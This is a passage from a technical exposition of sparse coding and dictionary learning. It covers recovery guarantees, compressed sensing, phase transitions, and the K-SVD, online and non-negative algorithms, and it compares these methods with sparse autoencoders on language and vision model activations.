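Even the best possible dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions thus guarantees recovery for at most 12 active atoms. Adding atoms to the dictionary hardly changes this limit, because the bound levels off at 1/√m. Doubling the limit takes about four times as many dimensions. With randomly chosen atoms, the closest of the 8.4 million pairs typically has a cosine of about 0.23, which reduces the guarantee to two active atoms.

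Recovery can be guaranteed with more active atoms when the dictionary has more structure. For example, a dictionary for signals of 1,024 samples can join 1,024 single spikes with 1,024 sinusoids, the atoms of the Fourier transform. Every spike overlaps equally with every sinusoid, so μ = 1/32, and the general condition allows up to 16 active atoms. When a dictionary joins two orthogonal bases, as this one does, a code with k active atoms is the unique sparsest one if k < 1/μ, and L1 minimisation finds it if k < 0.914/μ. Here these conditions allow up to 31 and 29 active atoms, respectively. Feuer and Nemirovski proved in *On Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases* (2003) that the L1 condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

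The uniqueness limit is also exact in this example. A comb of 32 equally spaced spikes equals a sum of 32 sinusoids, so the signal has two 32-atom codes that share no atoms, and no algorithm could determine which one produced it.

### Noise

Real data rarely have an exact sparse code, and for a typical x every exact code needs m atoms. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that noise makes sparse inference unstable in general, then prove that it is stable when the code is sparse enough and the atoms overlap little. If the noise has length at most ε and the smallest active coefficient has absolute value a_min, orthogonal matching pursuit selects the correct atoms when

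k < ½(1 + 1/μ) − ε/(μ · a_min)

For five active atoms and the lowest possible coherence of 0.041, every active coefficient must exceed about 3.2 times the length of the noise.

The corresponding theorem for L1 minimisation requires k < ¼(1 + 1/μ), which allows six active atoms at this size. With five active atoms, it guarantees that the recovered code is within about 4.3ε of the true one, but the two codes may still use different atoms. Reading the atoms as causes requires identifying the correct ones, which can be guaranteed only under stricter conditions.

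### Compressed sensing

The same mathematics led to compressed sensing. A camera records every pixel, and a compression program then discards most of the data. *Introduction to Compressed Sensing* explains how a device can instead sense the data directly in compressed form. The device measures m weighted sums of a signal with p coefficients, where m is much smaller than p, and sparse inference reconstructs the signal. In x = Da, x is now the list of measurements, a is the unknown signal, and D describes the measuring device. If the signal is sparse in a wavelet basis, D also includes that basis.

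Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) opened *Robust Uncertainty Principles* with a puzzling experiment in which they sampled the Fourier transform of a standard medical test image along only 22 radial lines, with 512 samples on each. Setting the missing frequencies to zero, as common methods did, produced severe artefacts. They then looked for the image that matched the samples and had the smallest total variation, which is the L1 norm of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and this recovered the original exactly.

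In their main theorem, a signal has p samples, of which k are nonzero, and its Fourier transform is measured at a random set of about m frequencies. L1 minimisation recovers the signal exactly, with high probability, if k is at most a constant times m/log p. Randomness matters because some sets of frequencies fail for certain signals. The comb of 32 spikes has a Fourier transform that is nonzero at only 32 of the 1,024 frequencies, so measuring the other 992 would give only zeros. The theorem's explicit constant is very conservative. For 1,024 samples and a failure probability that shrinks in proportion to 1/p, it guarantees recovery only when k is at most about m/410, which is never more than two. In simulations with a few hundred to a few thousand samples, recovery succeeded more than 90% of the time when k was m/8 and more than half the time when k was m/4.

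*Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, 2006) showed that for certain classes of images, the required number of measurements grows only as p^(1/4) log^(5/2) p, where p is the number of pixels. *Near-Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2006) proved that a linear program can also use random measurements to accurately recover compressible signals, whose sorted coefficients shrink quickly without reaching zero. Donoho assumed a known transform, and Candes and Tao assumed a fixed basis, so neither result involves learning the atoms.

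The theory soon moved from coherence to the restricted isometry property. A matrix D has this property for codes with up to k active atoms, with constant δ, if every such code satisfies

(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Da‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

For two atoms of length 1, the smallest possible δ is the absolute value of their cosine, so coherence is the same property restricted to pairs. Recovery guarantees use δ for sets of 2k atoms, because the difference between two codes with k active atoms has at most 2k nonzero entries. If δ < 1 for 2k atoms, two different codes with k active atoms can't produce the same x. If δ is at most 0.41, L1 minimisation recovers every such code, and noise causes an error at most proportional to its size.

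Checking the property for a given matrix would again require a search through subsets, but random Gaussian matrices have it with high probability once

m ≥ C · k log(p/k)

for some constant C. The logarithm comes from the number of possible sets of active atoms, which is roughly (p/k)ᵏ. For any one set, the probability that a random matrix distorts lengths too much falls exponentially with m. To make a failure unlikely for all sets at once, m must therefore grow with the logarithm of their number, which is about k log(p/k). At a fixed ratio of atoms to dimensions, k can then grow in proportion to m, while the coherence condition allows growth only with √m.

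### Phase transitions

The conditions so far cover every sparse code, including rare bad cases such as the comb, but typical codes are much easier to recover. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the theorems guarantee recovery only with a single active atom. They tried to recover 100 random codes for each number of active atoms, and both L1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit succeeded with up to 26. With noise of one-tenth the signal's length, both still did very well with up to 15. Orthogonal matching pursuit did slightly better in the noiseless test, where the coefficients were Gaussian, but this advantage disappears when all active coefficients are +1 or −1.

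For L1 minimisation, theory predicts where typical recovery breaks down. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, describe the breakdown with two ratios, m/p and k/m. For random Gaussian dictionaries there is a curve that gives a critical k/m for each m/p. As the problem grows, the probability of recovering a random code tends to 1 below the curve and to 0 above it. When m is much smaller than p, the critical number of active atoms is about

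k = m / (2 log(p/m))

A signal with a million coefficients, 1,000 of them nonzero, therefore needs roughly 9,300 measurements.

The curve comes from the geometry of the codes with L1 norm at most 1. They form a cross-polytope, the higher-dimensional version of an octahedron, and a code with k active atoms lies on one of its faces. Multiplying by D projects the cross-polytope into m dimensions. L1 minimisation recovers the code exactly when its face stays on the surface of the projection, so the success rate is the fraction of faces that stay there. With the three atoms in the plane, an octahedron with 12 edges becomes a hexagon with 6, and the edge that joins d₁ and d₂ ends up inside.

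To find out whether the curve also holds for other matrices, Donoho and Tanner ran 2,948,000 optimisations, which took 6.8 years of processor time. They used eight non-Gaussian kinds of random matrix, including random rows of a Fourier-type transform and matrices made mostly of zeros. The problems had up to 1,600 coefficients, except those using random rows of a Hadamard matrix (a fixed pattern of +1 and −1 entries), which had at most 512. The 50% success points of all eight kinds lay close to the Gaussian curve. For Gaussian matrices with 1,600 coefficients, the success rate fell from 90% to 10% as k/m rose by only about 0.04. Statistical tests found differences between the kinds of matrix, but these shrank as the problems grew. According to *Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity* (2024), later theoretical work confirmed Donoho and Tanner's conjectures. The curve does not hold for a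 matrix of all ones, which recovers nothing, and the matrices in the experiment all had what Donoho and Tanner call a certain air of "weak independence".

For 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions without noise, the results compare as follows.

| Result | Largest k covered | What it ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, random atoms | 2 | Both algorithms recover every code |
| Coherence, lowest possible μ | 12 | Both algorithms recover every code |
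| Phase transition, random atoms | about 100 | L1 minimisation recovers nearly all codes |
| Spark, random atoms | 256 | Every code is the unique sparsest one |

### Applying the theorems to a learned dictionary

In compressed sensing, an engineer can choose random measurements, but the atoms of a learned dictionary have to fit the data. Two atoms that represent slightly shifted copies of the same edge can have a cosine similarity close to 1. If the dictionary contains even one such pair, the coherence condition guarantees recovery only for codes with one active atom. Recovery may still work well for most codes, but the phase transition for random matrices is not evidence that it does, because learned atoms are not random.

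All the theorems also assume that D is exact. If the learned dictionary is slightly wrong, the difference between the true and learned atoms, weighted by the coefficients, acts as additional noise. Suppose five atoms are active with coefficients of 1, and each learned atom is 10 degrees away from the true one. Each error then has length 0.17, and if the errors are roughly orthogonal, their sum has length 0.39. Even at the lowest possible coherence, the condition for orthogonal matching pursuit would require coefficients above about 1.2, so the guarantee no longer applies.

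Low coherence is not evidence that a learned dictionary is the true one. Rotating all the atoms together preserves the angles between them, so the spark, coherence and restricted isometry constants stay the same, even though the rotated atoms may have nothing to do with the data. The theorems can show that a code is correct only if the data are sparse sums of the dictionary's atoms. Identifiability, the separate problem of whether the data determine the atoms, requires assumptions about many data points together.

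## Algorithms for learning an overcomplete dictionary

Because the atoms and the codes depend on each other, most dictionary learning methods start with a guess, such as random vectors or randomly chosen data points, and then alternate between two steps:

1. Keep the dictionary D fixed and infer a sparse code for every data point.
2. Keep the codes fixed and change D to reduce the reconstruction error.

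Alternating minimisation learns a dictionary by repeating two steps. The first keeps the dictionary fixed and finds a sparse code for each data point separately, using any sparse inference method. The second keeps the codes fixed and updates the dictionary by solving a least-squares problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one. If each step solves its problem exactly, neither can raise the objective. Since the objective can't fall below zero, its value must converge.

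That value may not be the lowest, because the joint problem isn't convex. If D and A are a good solution, −D and −A are equally good, but halfway between them every entry is zero, so the reconstruction is also zero and the objective is higher. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends. This barrier is harmless because it separates two equivalent solutions, but others separate good dictionaries from bad ones.

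Alternating between updating the codes and updating the atoms can stop at a dictionary with nonzero error even when one with zero error exists. For example, suppose the data points are scattered along three lines from the origin through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each point may use one active atom. If two atoms end up on the first line and the third lies halfway between the other two lines, at (0.32, 0.95), every point on those two lines is reconstructed with a squared error of 10% of its squared length. The alternation stops there because the codes are already the best ones for these atoms and the atoms are the best ones for these codes.

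### The method of optimal directions

Kjersti Engan and colleagues published the method of optimal directions in 1999. It infers the codes with a greedy or similar algorithm, then replaces the whole dictionary with the least-squares solution for those codes:

D = XAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix XAᵀ sums the data points, weighted by how strongly each one uses each atom, and AAᵀ records how strongly atoms are active together. If no two atoms were ever active together, each new atom would be a weighted sum of the data points that use it. The inverse of AAᵀ corrects for data points that use several atoms. The algorithm then rescales the atoms to length 1.

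Olshausen and Field's rule (1996) moves the atoms a small step towards the same solution. In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) point out that infinitely many such steps, with the codes fixed, would reach it exactly. Reaching it in a single update is therefore much faster, but requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as there are atoms, which they considered nearly impractical for very large dictionaries. The new atoms also have to fit coefficients that the algorithm chose for the old ones.

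### K-SVD, one atom at a time

K-SVD removes the second limitation by changing an atom and its coefficients together. After inferring the codes, it goes through the dictionary and does the following for each atom:

1. Select the data points whose codes use the atom.
2. Subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from those points. The residuals show what the current atom has to explain.
3. Find the single direction, with one coefficient per point, that best fits the residuals.
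4. Make that direction the new atom and those coefficients its new coefficients, then continue with the next atom.

Step 3 takes the residuals as the columns of a matrix E and minimises ‖E − da‖² over a unit-length column vector d and a row a of coefficients. The product da has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of d. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation, gives the best rank-one fit directly. The new atom d is the first left singular vector of E, and the coefficients a are the first right singular vector times the largest singular value.

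Updating an atom and its coefficients together can reduce the error more than updating the atom alone. Suppose the atom (1, 0) has coefficients 2 and 1 for two data points, and the residuals without this atom are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The squared error with the atom included is 5. Least squares with fixed coefficients moves the atom to (1, 0.8) and lowers the error to 1.8. The rank-one fit moves the atom to (0.71, 0.71), changes both coefficients to 2.12 and lowers the error to 1.

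Step 1 preserves sparsity by restricting the fit to data points that already use the atom, so a coefficient that was zero stays zero. A rank-one fit to the residuals of all the data points would give nearly every point a nonzero coefficient on the atom. Because of the restriction, the algorithm can't skip inference and only update atoms, since the data points would never switch to different atoms.

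The algorithm updates atoms one at a time, so each atom is fitted to coefficients that earlier updates in the same pass have already improved. When Aharon and colleagues instead updated all atoms in parallel from the same old coefficients, the algorithm reached a worse solution and typically needed more than four times as many iterations.

If inference were perfect, no step could increase the error, and Aharon and colleagues conclude that the algorithm would then converge to a local minimum. However, an error that never increases could converge without the algorithm reaching a local minimum. Real inference methods are approximate, so a new code can be worse than the old one. Keeping the old code in such cases would prevent the error from rising, but Aharon and colleagues found that the algorithm converged in all their experiments without this safeguard.

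### From K-SVD back to k-means

K-SVD is named after k-means because it computes K singular value decompositions per iteration, just as k-means computes K means. If each code may contain only one nonzero coefficient, only one atom contributes to each data point. The residuals in step 2 are then the data points themselves, and each atom becomes the best single direction for the cluster of points that use it. If that coefficient must also equal 1, the best fit is the cluster's mean, and the algorithm is exactly k-means.

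Like k-means, K-SVD tends to get stuck in local minima, and Aharon and colleagues recommend two repairs. One is to replace an atom that few data points use, and the other is to replace one of two atoms that are nearly identical. In both cases, the new atom is the data point that the dictionary currently represents worst, rescaled to length 1.

Either repair would fix the dictionary that got stuck on the three lines. One of the two atoms on the first line is redundant, and the worst-represented data point lies on one of the other lines, say the one through (0, 1). Once the redundant atom moves to that line, it represents the points there. The atom at (0.32, 0.95) then represents only the points on the third line, so its next update moves it to (0.6, 0.8) and the error falls to zero.

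### Recovering known atoms and missing pixels

Aharon and colleagues first tested whether K-SVD could recover a known synthetic dictionary of 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions. They generated 1,500 data points, each a combination of three atoms, either without noise or with noise at one of several levels. They initialized the learned dictionary with data points and ran K-SVD for up to 80 iterations, using orthogonal matching pursuit with three active atoms. They counted an atom as recovered if the absolute cosine between it and the closest learned atom exceeded 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 8 degrees. They repeated the test 50 times at each noise level and compared K-SVD with the method of optimal directions and a probabilistic method.

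A companion paper, *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, reports a somewhat different test, with a dictionary of 30 atoms in 20 dimensions and 1,000 data points that each used seven atoms. K-SVD recovered 94% to 100% of the atoms when the signal had at least 100 times the power of the noise. The probabilistic method had achieved similar rates but needed about three to five times as many iterations.

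These tests were favourable to the algorithm. The data were sparse sums of atoms, and in the 50-atom test the algorithm was given the number of atoms used in each data point. Each atom also appeared in about 90 data points in that test, and in more than 230 in the companion test. For photographs or neural network activations, nobody knows the true number of atoms or whether a true dictionary exists.

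The image experiments therefore measured how useful the learned dictionary was for filling in missing pixels. Aharon and colleagues trained a dictionary of 441 atoms on 11,000 patches of 8 × 8 pixels from face images, then deleted random pixels from a face outside the training set. They used orthogonal matching pursuit to find a code for each patch from its remaining pixels, then filled in the missing pixels by combining the full atoms with the weights in that code. The companion paper reports that with half the pixels missing, the root mean squared error was 7.1 for the learned dictionary and 18.4 for a standard dictionary of 441 Haar wavelets (step-shaped patterns).

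The learned atoms also improved compression by up to 1 to 2 decibels at rates below 1.5 bits per pixel. But the only test image was a face, and the dictionary had been trained on faces, whereas the wavelets were designed for images in general. The results show the value of adapting a dictionary to a class of images, but they don't show that the atoms correspond to the causes of those images. Other researchers later ran K-SVD on word vectors and did try to interpret the atoms.

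### Learning from a stream of data

K-SVD and the method of optimal directions go through the whole training set in every iteration. This becomes impractical for video, where each frame supplies roughly one patch per pixel. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, presented an algorithm that takes one data point, or a small batch, at a time. It infers the code a of a new point x with the current dictionary and adds the result to two running matrices:

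G ← G + aaᵀ

H ← H + xaᵀ

It then improves the atoms one by one with

u = dⱼ + (hⱼ − Dgⱼ)/Gⱼⱼ

dⱼ ← u / max(‖u‖, 1)

where gⱼ and hⱼ are the j-th columns of G and H. The second line enforces the cap on the atom's length. After a whole pass through the data, G and H are the same matrices AAᵀ and XAᵀ that appear in the method of optimal directions, except that the codes come from successive versions of the dictionary. The online algorithm needs neither a matrix inverse nor a learning rate.

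The algorithm saves a lot of memory because the update needs only G and H, so x and a can be discarded. For patches of 100 pixels and 256 atoms, the two matrices hold about 91,000 numbers, however many patches the algorithm has processed. Storing just 100,000 patches would take 10 million numbers.

The drawback is that G and H contain old codes, which the algorithm inferred with worse dictionaries and never recomputes. Mairal and colleagues show why this does little harm in the long run. The objective with the old codes is never below the objective with freshly inferred ones, so it is an upper bound. After t data points, each update changes the dictionary by an amount of order 1/t, and the gap between the bound and the true objective shrinks to zero. For large data sets, they also suggest giving recent codes more weight.

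Mairal and colleagues proved that the dictionary approaches the set of stationary points, where no small change improves the objective to first order. The proof assumes that the data are bounded, that the lasso gives a unique code for each point and that G stays well away from being singular. It doesn't guarantee the best dictionary, and they note that no algorithm in the literature at the time could. In their experiments, the online method was significantly faster than earlier ones on both small and large sets of image patches. They also used it to learn a dictionary from a 12-megapixel photograph and fill in missing parts of the image.

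Processing data this way also suits the goal of learning, which is usually a low average error on new data. The error on the training set only approximates that average, so minimising it to high precision can waste computation.

### Parts that can only add up

The algorithms described so far allow negative coefficients and atoms with negative entries, so atoms can cancel each other. For example, one atom may contain a whole face while another subtracts a nose that doesn't match the image. Hoyer notes in *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002) that such cancellation conflicts with the intuitive idea of assembling a whole from parts.

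Non-negative matrix factorisation minimises ‖X − DA‖² with no negative entries allowed in D or A. Because no term in the sum can be negative, if the reconstruction of an image is exact, no active atom can contribute more to a pixel than the pixel's value. Every active atom must therefore be black wherever the image is black. An atom used in many different images can contain only what those images share, which favours small, local patterns. When Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied the method to faces in 1999, the atoms resembled lips, noses and eyes, while PCA and k-means-style clustering produced patterns covering the whole face.

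Sparsity is only a side effect here, and as Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* points out, the user can't control how sparse the result is. Non-negative sparse coding adds that control by minimising

½‖X − DA‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of A)

with no negative entries and with atoms of length 1. For fixed atoms, Hoyer updates every coefficient by multiplication:

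new coefficient = old coefficient × (match with the data) / (match with the reconstruction + λ)

Hoyer's update increases a coefficient if its atom's inner product with the data is greater than λ plus the atom's inner product with the current reconstruction, and decreases it if the inner product with the data is smaller. The coefficient can't become negative, and the objective never increases. For example, with λ = 0.5 and a single atom whose inner product with the data is 3, a coefficient that starts at 1 goes to 2, 2.4 and 2.48, approaching the soft-thresholding value of 2.5. Hoyer updates the atoms by taking a gradient step, setting negative entries to zero and rescaling each atom to length 1.

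Hoyer separated the effects of the two constraints in a small experiment on 3 × 3 pixel images built from ten known atoms: the six single bars (rows and columns) and the four double bars made of two neighbouring rows or columns. Non-negative sparse coding with ten atoms recovered all of them. Plain non-negative factorisation found the six single bars when it had six atoms, but with ten atoms it no longer found all six.

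Six single bars already reproduce every image exactly, so further atoms can't lower the error. Double-bar atoms can, however, lower the penalty. With atoms of length 1, a double bar of brightness 1 takes a single coefficient of √6, or about 2.45, while two single bars need coefficients that sum to about 3.46. The data in this experiment did contain double bars, but the penalty can also favor merging separate parts that merely tend to occur together, which is how the feature absorption described earlier arises.

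The companion paper also adapts K-SVD to this setting, with non-negative inference and a rank-one fit that sets negative entries to zero. It tests the adapted algorithm on 3,000 sums of five images each, drawn from 90 shifted pictures of the ten digits. Without noise, the learned dictionary differed from the true one by 0.70 after 60 iterations, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences. The difference for Hoyer's algorithm was 0.81 after 1,500 iterations. K-SVD had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the exact number of atoms in each image.

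### K-SVD on transformer embeddings

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, produce vectors with thousands of dimensions, and a training set can contain millions of them. The usual tool for finding dictionaries in such data is the sparse autoencoder, which infers codes in one pass instead of searching. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, which first appeared in 2025, asked whether alternating minimisation would find better dictionaries at this scale. They made four changes to K-SVD:

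- Matching pursuit infers the codes, with the overlaps between atoms computed once in advance.
- Up to 128 processors each update a different atom at the same time, then share their results before the next group of atoms.
- An iterative method computes only the leading singular vector instead of the full decomposition.
- Each iteration uses a new batch of data.

The parallel updates are a compromise between the original sequential updates and the fully parallel version that had performed poorly in 2006. Valentin and colleagues report that this compromise barely slows convergence. Learning 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million vectors, each using 20 active atoms, took about 8 minutes. They estimated from a smaller problem that ordinary K-SVD would need more than 30 days.

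The vectors came from two language models, Gemma-2-2B (2,304 dimensions) and Pythia-160M (768 dimensions). The dictionaries had 4,096 or 16,384 atoms, with 20, 40 or 80 active at once. Valentin and colleagues compared them with published sparse autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench, a standard benchmark:

- how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its original vectors
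- how well short descriptions of atoms predict when they are active
- how rarely atoms absorb one another's meanings
- how well a few coefficients predict a known concept
- how well removing a few atoms removes a misleading correlation from a classifier
- how well the atoms separate different attributes of the same thing

With a 4,096-atom dictionary for Gemma, DB-KSVD beat the standard sparse autoencoder on every measure except the description-based one and one instance of concept prediction. It was generally competitive with newer designs, except on the description-based measure.

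Overlap between atoms may explain this. With 4,096 atoms, many were almost identical to another, especially when few were active at once. Aharon and colleagues had replaced such near-duplicates directly. Valentin and colleagues instead trained groups of atoms in sequence, each on what the previous groups had left unexplained. This Matryoshka version reduced the overlap and improved the scores for descriptions and absorption, but was slightly worse at predicting text and removing misleading correlations. With 16,384 atoms, it no longer significantly improved the description scores.

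They also tested two versions of DINOv2, a vision model, on about 1.3 million images. These are the results for 4,096 atoms with 32 active at once, where higher is better.

| Vectors | Method | Variance explained | Predicting a class from one coefficient | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S, 384 dimensions | Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.915 | 0.723 |
| | DB-KSVD | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
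| DINOv2-B, 768 dimensions | Sparse autoencoder | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.797 |
| | DB-KSVD | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.802 |

DB-KSVD reconstructed the vectors better, while single coefficients from the autoencoder predicted image classes better. The test computed coefficients for both dictionaries with matching pursuit, so that differences in inference would not affect the comparison. But DB-KSVD had trained with matching pursuit and the autoencoder had not, which may explain part of DB-KSVD's advantage in reconstruction. About half of DB-KSVD's nonzero coefficients were negative, compared with about 5% of the autoencoder's. An atom whose positive and negative coefficients represent different things may be a poorer detector of a single class, although the experiment did not test this.

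Valentin and colleagues suggest that K-SVD and the autoencoders perform similarly, despite their differences, because both are close to the theoretical limit. That is possible, but both methods also assume that the vectors are sparse sums of atoms, and if this is partly wrong, it could limit their performance to the same level. The benchmark may also be insensitive to some differences between dictionaries. The result is better evidence that the autoencoders' simple inference did not cause them to miss much that K-SVD could find than that either method is near the limit.

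*LLM Inference in a Flash!* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes K-SVD and the method of optimal directions as "often prohibitively expensive" for language model activations. The 30-day estimate supports this for the original K-SVD, but the 8-minute run shows that it doesn't apply to every form of alternating minimisation. DB-KSVD still needs about 80 GB of memory for 128 processor threads. With 4,096 atoms, raising the number of active atoms from 40 to 80 increased the time per batch from 11 to 338 seconds.

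Zhao and colleagues wanted to compress the key-value cache, the vectors that a language model stores for the text it has processed so far. They needed one dictionary for the keys and another for the values in each layer, or 64 dictionaries for a 32-layer model. In preliminary experiments, training an encoder and a dictionary together could be unstable and gave poor reconstructions when codes had to be very sparse. They therefore dropped the encoder, inferred the codes with a form of matching pursuit that never selects the same atom twice, and trained only the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. Olshausen and Field's 1996 algorithm also inferred the codes without a trained encoder and learned only the dictionary.

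## When the learned dictionary is the true one

A dictionary that reconstructs its data with few active atoms can still differ from the one that generated them. For a method to return the true dictionary, three separate claims have to hold:

1. The data determine the dictionary, so no other dictionary of the same size gives equally sparse codes.
2. The method's objective has its minimum at that dictionary.
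3. The algorithm reaches the minimum.

In the earlier example of three atoms in the plane, if each data point uses one atom, the points lie on three lines, and the lines determine the atoms. If each point uses two atoms, the points fill the plane, and almost any other three atoms would fit them equally well. Even when the data determine the dictionary, an L1 objective may be lower for a different one, because it depends on the sizes of the coefficients as well as their number. Alternating minimisation can also stop before reaching the true dictionary, as it did in the previous section with one atom halfway between two lines.

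### How overlapping subspaces determine single atoms

Suppose each data point combines two atoms. Points that use d₁ and d₂ fill one plane through the origin, and points that use d₂ and d₃ fill another. If the three atoms are linearly independent, the two planes meet only along the line through d₂. With k active atoms, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces, and the intersection of all the subspaces that contain an atom is the line through that atom.

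A proof of uniqueness must also rule out every other dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, did this by counting. Four atoms form six pairs, so among seven points from the plane of d₁ and d₂, at least two must use the same pair in any alternative four-atom dictionary. If those two points do not lie on one line through the origin, they span the plane, so the alternative pair spans it too. The same argument applies to every pair of original atoms, so both dictionaries generate the same planes. A combinatorial lemma then matches their individual atoms.

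The lemma can fail in too few dimensions. For example, suppose four atoms point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and each data point uses only two neighbouring atoms, with the last and first counted as neighbours. If (1, 1, 0) replaces the second atom and (0, 1, 1) replaces the fourth, each of the four planes spanned by the original neighbouring pairs still contains two atoms. Both dictionaries therefore explain all the data with two active atoms per point. Hillar and Sommer exclude such cases by requiring any 2k atoms to be linearly independent, the same spark condition that makes codes unique when the dictionary is known.

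In one experiment on images, random projections compressed 16 × 16 pixel patches to half their dimensions, and sparse coding then learned a dictionary from the compressed data. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches recovered the familiar oriented edges, so the codes had survived the compression.

### Noise and missing combinations

Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires data from every possible set of k atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, relaxed this requirement and allowed noise. Their conditions are:

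- Every atom belongs to the same number r of the observed sets.
- For each atom, the sets that contain it have no other atom in common.
- The atoms in any two observed sets are linearly independent when taken together.
- Each set supplies more than (k − 1) × C(p, k) data points, any k of them linearly independent, where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from p.
- The error is below a threshold that depends on the dictionary and the codes.

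Suppose another dictionary of p atoms reproduces every noiseless point to within ε, using at most k atoms for each. Then, after reordering and rescaling, each of its atoms is within a constant times ε of a true atom. The constant is large when the subspaces meet at small angles. If the atoms also satisfy the spark condition and ε is small enough, the codes agree to within a similar error.

For 16 atoms with four active, there are 1,820 possible sets. If the atoms are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid, the eight sets formed by its rows and columns are enough to satisfy the condition on sets. The theorem then requires 5,461 points per set, or 43,688 in total. But for 256 atoms with ten active, even using only 256 sets requires about 6 × 10²⁰ points. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in small simulations, the argument almost always succeeded with a small fraction of the points the theorem requires. No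 efficient procedure is known for checking the conditions in general.

### Minima of the L1 objective

A short calculation shows when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 norm. Take two atoms in the plane with cosine c, no noise, and independent coefficients with random signs. Tilt d₁ slightly towards d₂ by an amount t, keeping its length at 1. To first order, the coefficients that reproduce the same point become

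a₁(1 + ct) and a₂ − ta₁

The change in the first coefficient adds ct|a₁| to the L1 norm. The change in the second averages to zero when a₂ is nonzero, because the signs are random, but adds |ta₁| when a₂ is zero. A small tilt in either direction therefore raises the average norm if a₂ is zero in more than a fraction |c| of the data points. For the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), c is 0.6, so each coefficient must be zero more than 60% of the time for small tilts of either atom to raise the norm. If the coefficients are active half the time, minimizing the L1 norm moves the dictionary away from the true atoms, even with unlimited data.

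Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass derived general conditions of this kind in 2010 for dictionaries that form a basis. These results are local, so a more distant dictionary may have a lower norm.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a similar condition for overcomplete dictionaries with an error term, a constant offset and non-negative coefficients. For a pair of atoms, the second atom's coefficient is shifted to have mean zero, then scaled so that its lowest value, originally zero, becomes −1. Over the data points where the first atom is inactive, the range of these scaled values must include the negative of the cosine of the angle between the atoms. Two independent sparse coefficients satisfy this at any angle, because each covers its whole range while the other is zero. The condition is necessary for a local optimum but not sufficient.

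Dorrell tested a sparse autoencoder trained on activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model. On the kind of text used for training, none of 14 million pairs of atoms violated the condition, but violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The test can therefore detect when a dictionary no longer suits its data. Passing it is weak evidence that the atoms are true, because every optimal dictionary passes, including one that has merged the real causes.

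### Algorithms with proofs

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied dictionaries with m atoms in m dimensions. They proved that on the order of m log m data points determine the dictionary when the codes are random and sparse, and they gave a polynomial-time algorithm, ER-SpUD.

The algorithm relies on the fact that an invertible dictionary preserves weighted sums of rows. Every weighted sum of the rows of the data matrix X is also a weighted sum of the rows of the code matrix A. Combining several rows of A usually fills in zeros, so the sparsest sums are single rows, each containing one atom's coefficients. ER-SpUD finds them as follows:

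1. Pair the data points at random, and add the two points in each pair to get a vector r.
2. For each r, find the weights w that minimise ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1. The constraint rules out w = 0.
3. Keep the sparsest linearly independent results as the rows of A, and solve for D.

Step 2 is a linear program, so the search has no false minima. The original proof covers codes with up to about √m active atoms, which is ten in 100 dimensions, and requires on the order of m² log² m data points. Spielman and colleagues conjectured that m log m would be enough. In 100 dimensions, m² log² m is about 212,000 and m log m is about 460, before constant factors. Adamczak's *A Note on the Sample Complexity of the Er-SpUD Algorithm* (2016) proved the conjecture for a modified version of the algorithm, and *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) reached the same order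 with a slight modification. Adamczak also notes a later algorithm by Ju Sun, Qing Qu and John Wright that allows up to half the atoms to be active if the nonzero coefficients are Gaussian.

ER-SpUD does not work for overcomplete dictionaries, which have no inverse. Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge, Tengyu Ma and Ankur Moitra gave polynomial-time algorithms for these in 2015. The number of atoms may exceed the dimension by a constant factor, and the coherence μ must be low. The number of active atoms can be of order 1/(μ log m), not far below the ½(1 + 1/μ) limit for known dictionaries. The number of data points needed grows as pk, up to logarithmic factors. To initialize the dictionary, the algorithms take two data points that share an atom and weight all the data by their inner products with both. The shared atom then appears as the direction of greatest weighted variance. After initialization, the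 algorithms alternate between thresholding the inner products Dᵀx and adjusting the atoms. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it levels off at a small value.

These proofs assume that the sets of active atoms are close to random and, in the overcomplete case, that active coefficients are well away from zero. Real data may satisfy neither assumption.

### Atoms that always occur together

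If two atoms are always active together, every subspace spanned by a sample's active atoms contains both or neither. The subspaces that contain them intersect in at least a plane, and sparsity alone can't determine which two directions in that intersection are the atoms. An additional assumption, such as independent non-Gaussian coefficients, could separate them. If the two coefficients are also proportional, nothing can separate the atoms, and the pair is effectively a single atom.

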